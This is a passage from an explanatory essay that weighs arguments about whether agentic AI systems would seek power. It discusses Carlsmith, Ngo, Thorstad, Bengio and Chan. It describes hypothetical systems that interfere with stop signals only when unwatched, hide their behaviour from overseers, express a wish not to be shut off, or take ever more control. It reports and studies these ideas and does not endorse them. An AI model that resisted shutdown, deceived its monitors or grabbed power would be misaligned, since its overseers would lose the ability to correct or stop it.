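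A more practical problem is that users can restore a pillar that was removed from a model. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability of answers to questions and has no goals of its own. But they warn that a user could put it in a loop like the one Soares's critics described, in which a program carries out its answers and feeds back the results. The model and program together would then have all three pillars. They therefore propose using the Scientist AI to block answers that are too likely to cause harm, and say that laws and international agreements will also be necessary.

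Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, don't try to draw a line between agents and other systems. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency:

- It can achieve a goal that people give it without instructions on how to do so.
- Its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- It acts *as if* someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
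- It makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

A search engine scores low for reviewing the literature on a subject because the user has to choose the queries and read the papers. A system that took the subject and returned a finished review would score higher. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, adopts the four characteristics because it finds no widely accepted definition of "AI agent".

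None of the four concerns how a system responds when people intervene. The program that writes the literature review could score highly on all of them and still stop as soon as its user closed the window. Chan and colleagues report an experiment in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express aims such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off. They stress that expressing a desire to pursue a goal is different from pursuing it, but they treat the result as a reason for caution about making systems more agentic.

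### What the mental words were doing

Mental words let people predict a lot from little information. If someone says that a system wants to finish its jobs, we expect it to deal with a phone call to the data centre much as it dealt with the stop signal. If we know only that its policy averaged nine jobs out of ten in training, we can't predict how it would respond to the call. Bengio and colleagues recommend anticipating deception by putting oneself "in the shoes of the AI" and working out its best course of action, given some plausible goals. This may well be the quickest way to make predictions, but it relies on a human ability to recognize the same goal in completely new surroundings, which the system may not share.

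Patience is even harder to derive from the restatement. Training can reward a system for giving something up now only if the benefit arrives before the run ends. A run of ten jobs can't reward a policy for obeying every stop signal this year so that it is out of reach next year. Ngo accepts that training tasks won't match the scale of the tasks we care about, so systems won't learn very long-term goals directly. He thinks they might acquire such goals by generalization, much as humans evolved in small groups but some now try to influence the world centuries ahead. Carlsmith likewise expects training on tasks with many steps to produce systems that look further ahead, though he thinks short-sightedness may be easier to produce and check for than most properties of an objective.

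A system can conceal its behaviour only if that behaviour depends on what its overseers can see. Suppose developers could choose among 1,000 policies, of which 900 never interfere with a stop, 60 interfere openly, and 40 interfere only when nobody is watching. If they reject every policy that they catch interfering, 940 remain. The share that would interfere falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, but all of those policies interfere only when unobserved. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on whether the real number of such policies is 40 or 0. Critics can say that they are rare because they have to distinguish watched from unwatched situations without ever making a mistake. Defenders can answer that training rewards making this distinction whenever interference raises the score if unobserved and lowers it if observed.

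The restated argument also doesn't show that a system that takes some power would take a catastrophic amount. In the example, the score can't exceed ten, so a second data centre wouldn't raise the score of a system that had already secured its ten jobs. It might if the developers scored the system on jobs per year with no upper limit. Carlsmith observes that most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A far more capable system might likewise take much more control than today's models do because taking it would be easier, which is similar to what people told Gallow about wealth.

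Even so, the system would have to be one for which more control kept being useful and nothing else counted against taking it, as Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. Thorstad argues that the known training failures are nowhere near this. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in surroundings with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. As with the agent that watered tomatoes, Thorstad replies that today's language models understand such mistakes, and that broader training makes the mistakes rarer and less extreme, much as it does in humans. Broader training may well help, but researchers would have to check this by testing systems' behavior and not only their verbal answers.

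Carlsmith also considers systems that misbehave without taking control. He imagines one that manages an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A. This is harmful, but the system does nothing to gain or keep power. A more sophisticated version might plan carefully for town A without ever evaluating plans that involve taking control. Training might produce such systems, since it will presumably penalize power-seeking that developers can see. But he thinks producing them would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep leaving out plans that were useful according to its model of the world.

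Defenders can reply that behavioural wanting fills all these gaps without assuming anything about an inner life. If a system reliably finds new routes to an outcome, we can expect it to find one around a phone call. Its routes can include waiting when the outcome is distant, concealment when people would object, and taking more control when more control keeps helping. On this view, the risk argument requires only the kind of competence that developers are already trying to produce, not desires.

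Critics can accept all of these conditionals and still dispute whether the condition in the first one is met. Working around failed commands and missing files doesn't show that a system's wants are wide enough or last long enough. A defender who replies that a system with a wide enough behavioural want would do these things is only repeating the definition.

The disagreement is now at least about something researchers can test. They could penalize a system for interfering with stop signals in twenty settings, then test it in a twenty-first. If the system didn't interfere there either, even with no sign that anyone was watching, that would support the critics. If it interfered again whenever the monitoring lapsed or the reward for finishing grew, that would support the defenders. A result from hour-long tasks would not settle the question for systems that run for years.

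### Harms that need no goals

AI systems can also do serious damage without steering towards anything beyond their assigned tasks. Chan and colleagues mention evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also worry that people will give up power gradually. Each company or ministry may have good reasons to delegate one more decision, and none may consider the overall loss of control large enough to concern it. Or power may stay with humans but become concentrated in the small group who build and own the systems.

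Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks other harms are easier to contain. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it won't act to keep that power when people intervene. But this is less reassuring the more power people have already given it. A tax office that has dismissed everyone who understood the old procedures may be unable to operate without its new system, even if the system would do nothing to stop people from switching it off.
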